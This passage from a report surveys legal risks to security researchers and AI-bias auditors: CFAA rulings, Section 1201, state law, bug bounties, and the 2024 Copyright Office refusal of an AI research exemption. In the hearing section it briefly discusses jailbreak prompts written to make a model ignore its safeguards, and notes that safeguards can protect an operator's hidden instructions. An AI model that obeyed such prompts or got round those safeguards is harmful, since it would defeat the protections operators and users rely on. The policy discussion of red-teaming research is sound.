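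A security group argued in a court brief that the decision could discourage companies and hackers from disclosing flaws (Dinzeo, 2025, *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA*). The facts are very different from good-faith research, but the rule about the timing of authorization could also apply to it. If a researcher goes outside a program's scope and the company later decides it doesn't mind, the company can decline to sue, but under *Sullivan* its approval doesn't erase a completed offence. That makes Elazari's preference for clear authorization in advance more important. Sullivan has asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and the Court's docket for *Sullivan v. United States* (2026) listed his petition for the justices' conference on 25 June 2026.

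### The dispute over "loss"

The main dispute over the $5,000 loss threshold is whether the cost of an investigation counts when nothing was damaged. In *Van Buren*, Barrett wrote that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as the corruption of files. She was using those definitions to interpret a different phrase in a criminal case, and courts disagree about how far her remark limits private suits. Under a strict reading, the hub maker's fees for consultants who find no damage probably won't count towards the $5,000.

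McCarthy (2026), in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm*, a guest post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, describes a regional divide among trial courts. Those in the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits, which include New York, Pennsylvania and California, have increasingly required companies to tie investigation costs to technological harm from the start of a case. Those in the Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which include Texas, Illinois and Florida, have been much less inclined to do so. In January 2026, in *Moxie Pest Control v. Nielsen*, the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to reject that requirement squarely. A company in Utah or Colorado can now reach $5,000 in losses more easily than one in much of the country.

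In *Ryanair v. Booking.com*, a jury unanimously found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA, but the judge threw out the verdict because Ryanair had not proved that its losses met the $5,000 threshold. That took four and a half years, and the two sides spent many millions on lawyers, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* (2025). Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit. An independent researcher could not pay for a defence like that, and might have to give in to a claim that would eventually fail.

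Congress could settle both disputes by defining authorization and loss more precisely. Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced Aaron's Law, a bill to narrow the CFAA, in 2013. In July 2025, EFF wrote that such efforts had made little progress, partly because the Justice Department and large technology companies were unwilling to support them.

### Section 1201, contracts and state law

In the October 2021 triennial rulemaking, the Librarian of Congress dropped a condition that tied the Section 1201 exemption for security research to the CFAA. The 2018 exemption had required research to comply with all other applicable laws, including the CFAA, so a researcher with a possible CFAA problem could also lose the exemption and face a circumvention claim for the same project. The rule now states that qualifying for the exemption is no defence under other laws, but a researcher who violates the CFAA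 while testing the hub's server no longer automatically loses the exemption for decrypting the software.

Contract claims have changed little since Elazari wrote about them, and rulings like *Durenleau* may lead more companies to bring them. Companies can still solve the problem by changing their terms. In 2024 students at a New York University law clinic updated disclose.io's standard policy to take account of *Van Buren*, according to Shim and Chen (2024), in *Leading Cybersecurity NGO and NYU TLP Clinic Collaborate to Improve Protections*. The students also drafted an agreement, with its own safe harbor provisions, that researchers can offer to a company.

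State anti-hacking laws are a separate risk, because neither *Van Buren* nor the federal charging policy controls how states interpret and enforce them. A company could still report a researcher to state authorities, as Voatz did with a student researcher in 2019. Voatz's bug bounty program had promised to treat testing within its rules as authorized, but Voatz said the student had not asked for permission first. Cable and colleagues reply that the program didn't require permission, and that Voatz rewrote its safe harbor to exclude the student's activity after the story became public. HackerOne later removed Voatz from its platform, the first company it had removed.

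### Elazari's claims before 2021 and now

Elazari does not appear to have commented publicly on *Van Buren* or the 2022 policy. The table applies these developments to the legal risks she described in 2017 and 2018, and its assessments are not hers.

| Legal risk | Before 2021 | Late 2026 | Does her claim still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA prosecution | Some appeals courts treated breaking a computer-use policy as a crime, and federal guidance only discouraged such charges | A bad motive alone no longer makes access a crime, and federal prosecutors should decline good-faith research | Much less than before, although getting past a technical barrier without permission can still be a crime |
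| CFAA lawsuit | In some courts, a company could base a claim on a breach of its terms | Terms alone are a weaker basis, but a cease-and-desist letter strengthens a claim, and courts disagree about investigation costs | Largely, with more variation between regions |
| Section 1201 | The security research exemption required compliance with all other laws | That condition is gone, but the basic ban on circumvention remains | Partly for security research, and fully for testing outside the exemption |
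| Breach of contract | A company could sue or close the researcher's account | The same | Yes |
| State anti-hacking law | Risk varied by state | The same, since the federal policy doesn't bind state prosecutors | Yes |

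## Why did Elazari support a copyright exemption for AI research, and why was it refused?

Elazari supported the exemption because she thought that people who test AI systems for bias face the same legal risks as security researchers, with less protection. In October 2024 the Copyright Office agreed that research on AI bias is valuable and probably doesn't infringe copyright. But it refused the exemption because it found that companies' control over user accounts, rather than Section 1201, was holding the research back.

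### Paying people to find biased algorithms

Writing as Elazari Bar On, she had compared the two groups in a 2018 essay for Vice's technology site Motherboard, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*. She wrote that legislators and academics were designing rules to hold companies accountable for harmful algorithms, while the people best placed to expose those algorithms were "risking legal liability". She meant algorithmic auditors, who test a system from the outside to learn how it treats different people.

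Auditors often need test accounts with invented details, or automated tools that collect results in bulk. In *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, a set of slides from August 2018, Elazari quoted Facebook terms that banned false personal information, second accounts and automated collection without permission. An auditor would break the first two rules by creating two fictional users, identical except for gender, to compare the job adverts each one sees.

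Elazari proposed an "Algorithmic Bug Bounty", in which companies would reward and legally protect outsiders, including ordinary users, who report "bias bugs". She expected this to take years, partly because a biased result doesn't yet cost a company as much as a massive data breach. She suggested starting with unpaid programs or a few invited testers. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, reported that Twitter, Rockstar Games and others did begin using bounties for problems beyond security, including algorithmic harm. It added that relatively little research had examined the conditions under which such bounties might work.

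### The proposed exemption

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition behind the 2024 hearing, asking for an exemption to research bias in generative AI models. OpenPolicy, HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group coordinated by Harley Geiger, supported him and asked the Office for a broader exemption. The Council's wording, reproduced in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), covered good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs" in any AI system. Its safeguards came from the exemption for good-faith security research.

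The Council also copied that exemption's requirement that researchers either use a lawfully acquired device or have the owner's or operator's authorization. Someone who tests a chatbot on its developer's servers without permission meets neither condition, so the wording would have excluded most of the research the proposal's supporters described.

### Test accounts and terms of service

At the U.S. Copyright Office hearing on 17 April 2024, Elazari cited *Sandvig v. Barr* as an example of auditing with test accounts. She argued that terms of service forbidding such accounts, combined with a company's power to suspend them, can stop useful testing.

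Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, described how this had affected his lab. He and his colleagues were considering a study of OpenAI's systems, so they read the terms and emailed the company, which never replied. They worried that they could be liable for testing that violated the terms, and for opening another account if OpenAI suspended the first.

Steven Englund, a lawyer for trade groups in the video-game, film, news and music industries, replied that if researchers were dropping projects for fear of breaking the terms, an exemption wouldn't help, because it can't excuse a breach of contract. He had also found no mention of circumvention or Section 1201 in an open letter that the researchers relied on, which more than 350 people had signed. Longpre answered that the letter did mention fear of legal reprisal, and that it named no statutes because it was a community letter.

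Geiger accepted that an exemption would remove only liability under Section 1201 and that companies could still suspend accounts. Englund had the stronger argument here, because the researchers' most concrete examples concerned accounts and terms, which an exemption would not change.

### How much AI, and which harms?

Elazari wanted the exemption to cover AI broadly, because government policy defines AI broadly and bias isn't confined to generative systems. She also wanted it to cover harms beyond security, such as discrimination and unreliable output.

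Englund objected that AI is now everywhere, so the proposal would let people circumvent the protection on video games with AI features and on streaming services that use AI to recommend films or music. Michael Ayers, counsel for the body that licenses Blu-ray copy protection, asked whether the exemption would apply if someone wanted to test for racial bias in a disc player that uses AI to sharpen the picture.

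Geiger called that "a terrific example" of research the exemption should allow. He pointed out that the security research exemption already covers computer programs in general, so his proposal was narrower. This comparison addresses the complaint about breadth in principle, but Geiger had also confirmed that the opponents read the proposal correctly. The supporters had submitted no evidence that Section 1201 was obstructing research on disc players, games or streaming services.

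### Should the Office have waited?

The Copyright Office was still studying AI and copyright, and one of its lawyers asked whether it should wait three years before deciding. Elazari said it should not, because the government had already concluded that outside testing was useful, even if copyright in AI might be unsettled. She cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the federal cybersecurity and standards agencies, and a New York law requiring third-party audits of certain systems.

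Englund thought this activity was a reason to wait and see what rules emerged. David Taylor, counsel for the DVD licensing body, added that security researchers had won their exemption by bringing detailed examples to successive rulemakings, and that the AI researchers had no comparable record. Elazari's evidence showed that officials valued the testing, but to grant an exemption the Office needed evidence that Section 1201 was hindering it.

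### Why not rely on companies?

Some AI companies run programs that give approved researchers access. Elazari said these were "very, very, very limited" and open to a selected few, a particular problem for bias research, which benefits from testers with varied backgrounds. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne said that even a tester hired to examine one company's product may find a flaw in an underlying model that belongs to another company, and may hesitate to report it because that company never agreed to the testing.

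Morgan Reed, president of ACT, a trade association for app makers, defended some of the limits. He said a security tester either gets into a machine or doesn't, but whether an AI's answer is biased can depend on the culture and setting. That makes it harder to decide which reports deserve a reward, which is also a problem for the bounties Elazari proposed in 2018.

When the discussion turned to self-regulation, Elazari brought up disclose.io. She said companies had not broadly adopted safe harbor contracts even in security, although federal agencies had promoted them. The existing contracts focused on security, and she thought it unrealistic to expect companies to volunteer the same protection for AI research. In 2018 she had promoted standard contracts as something researchers could use without waiting for Congress, but by 2024 she was telling the government that contracts were not enough.

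### The dispute over "solely"

The security research exemption is limited by the word "solely", and OpenPolicy asked the Copyright Office to leave that word out of the AI exemption. The Office had kept it in the security research exemption in 2021 because it saw no specific evidence that the word deterred anyone, so Brandy Karl, one of the Office's lawyers, asked Elazari for such evidence.

Elazari said she had once received a bounty for this kind of work. She argued that if researchers earn money from a project, it becomes unclear whether they did it solely for research. Fees paid to testing firms and grants to academics raise the same doubt. She added that the exemption would still be valuable with the word "solely" in it.

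Geiger was on the same side but thought the Office had already settled the point. He recalled it saying in the 2021 round that the exemption still covered researchers who published a paper or did testing as part of a job. The Council had therefore kept "solely" in its own draft.

The word "solely" later helped Geiger answer Reed, who asked whether a company could study a competitor's model under the exemption and use what it learned to train its own. Geiger replied that this probably wouldn't be solely for research. His account of the 2021 round doesn't quite cover Elazari's example, since a freelancer who keeps a bounty is neither publishing a paper nor drawing a salary. But neither Geiger nor Elazari named a project that the word had prevented, and the Office's decision did not address the question.

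### Was the research circumvention at all?

Kevin Li of the NTIA asked whether a "jailbreak" prompt, written to get a model to ignore its safeguards, would violate Section 1201 without an exemption. Taylor said no. Ayers was sceptical, and Englund said the record was too thin for him to give an opinion. Geiger thought such a prompt would violate Section 1201 if the safeguard was blocking access to copyrighted material, and said the Office should say so in writing if it disagreed.

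This meant that, to win an exemption, supporters had to argue that the law might already forbid their own research. Opponents, who didn't want to encourage that research, could defeat the exemption by arguing that Section 1201 didn't apply to it. Because of Geiger's request, researchers could gain something even if the exemption was refused.

### Why the Office refused

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

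Perlmutter set out her reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She considered only generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers and offer online, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, because the evidence concerned those. People who download an open model can test it without an account that someone else can suspend. She accepted much of the supporters' case, finding that the research was probably noninfringing and that, if it did involve copying that needed a fair-use defence, all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers.

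The petition failed because its supporters didn't show that they could lawfully get the access they needed if Section 1201 were not in the way. Even without Section 1201, a company that doesn't want outsiders testing its system can suspend their accounts, restrict their use or change the model without telling them.

In their own submissions, the researchers also wrote that the risk of losing an account might "by itself" dissuade people. They relied on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper by Longpre and more than 20 colleagues, which lists Section 1201 among the legal risks to researchers. The paper warns that legal safe harbors don't prevent account suspensions. Perlmutter found no example in it of a project that Section 1201 had stopped.

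Reid Southen's experience with Midjourney was one of the few specific cases in the record. Midjourney banned him after he reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts and lost those too, but still finished the project. Midjourney's revised terms threatened legal action against users who tried to violate other people's intellectual property, but Perlmutter found no sign that the company had threatened Southen with a Section 1201 claim. In another study, researchers tested Baidu's chatbot only on a small scale because they might lose their account, but they didn't say that the law had deterred them.

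Perlmutter also doubted that the research involved circumvention. The table compares her view of each protection measure with the view of the NTIA, which the Register must consult.

| Protection measure | Register's view | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | A login controls access, but using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the account breaks the terms | Also outside Section 1201 |
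| Rate limits, which cap how often someone can use a system | Users don't have to supply anything, such as a password, to get past them, so they don't control access | Also outside Section 1201 |
| Algorithmic safeguards, which try to prevent harmful output | They don't control access to a copyrighted work, and the system handles a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt | Sometimes covered, for example if a safeguard protects the operator's hidden instructions to the model |

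Her conclusions depended on the evidence before her. She noted that hacking a login system could still violate Section 1201, and said she was not approving breaches of terms of service. She also worried that an exemption might imply that similar research outside its wording was illegal.

### Where the NTIA and the Justice Department differed

In its letter to the Office, NTIA (2024) recommended an exemption without the condition about lawfully acquired devices or authorization. It accepted that terms of service deter researchers but argued that Section 1201 adds to the deterrence, because its penalties can be much heavier than those for breach of contract. A researcher who would risk losing an account might still be deterred by the possibility of a federal lawsuit.

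That argument is plausible, but the evidence for it was weak. The NTIA relied on researchers' general statements about chilling effects, which Perlmutter called "vague" because they lacked specific examples. She also had "significant reservations" about dropping the authorization condition. Researchers would be using servers they had no legal right to access, and heavy testing could impose costs on the companies running them.

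As a fallback, the NTIA suggested reading the existing security research exemption to include some AI trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased or harmful output might count as a security flaw. Perlmutter declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and because its authorization condition would exclude most of the research.

The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the Office on 15 April 2024, two days before the hearing. It said that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs should be exempt in the same way as security research, and that the existing exemption might not cover research beyond security. Elazari and Geiger both cited the letter at the hearing. The letter mattered because the section helps enforce these laws. It was also consistent with the department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Perlmutter took the letter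 as support for the value of the research, which she didn't dispute. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in favour of protecting research into bias, provided that any exemption included clear signs of good faith.

Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the research was outside the scope of Section 1201 and that the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind that research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

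### Since the refusal

Researchers did get much of the written clarification Geiger had asked for. If a company accuses a researcher of circumvention for opening a second account to finish a bias study, the researcher's lawyer can now cite the Register's view that Section 1201 doesn't apply. A court could still disagree, and the company could still sue for breach of contract. Elazari does not appear to have commented publicly on the decision.

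If accounts and terms of service are the real obstacle, AI companies can remove it by authorizing AI trustworthiness research, as some already authorize security testing. They would also have to promise not to suspend people for research that follows the rules, because a promise not to sue doesn't keep an account open. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act, and that other agencies might have authority to help.

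She also invited researchers to try again in the next triennial rulemaking if they could show that Section 1201 was causing harm. The U.S. Copyright Office opened that proceeding, the tenth, in June 2026, set a deadline of 24 August for petitions, and issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. It is not clear whether anyone has petitioned again for an AI research exemption. A stronger petition would identify a project that someone gave up because of Section 1201, and a protection measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Exemptions from this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030.
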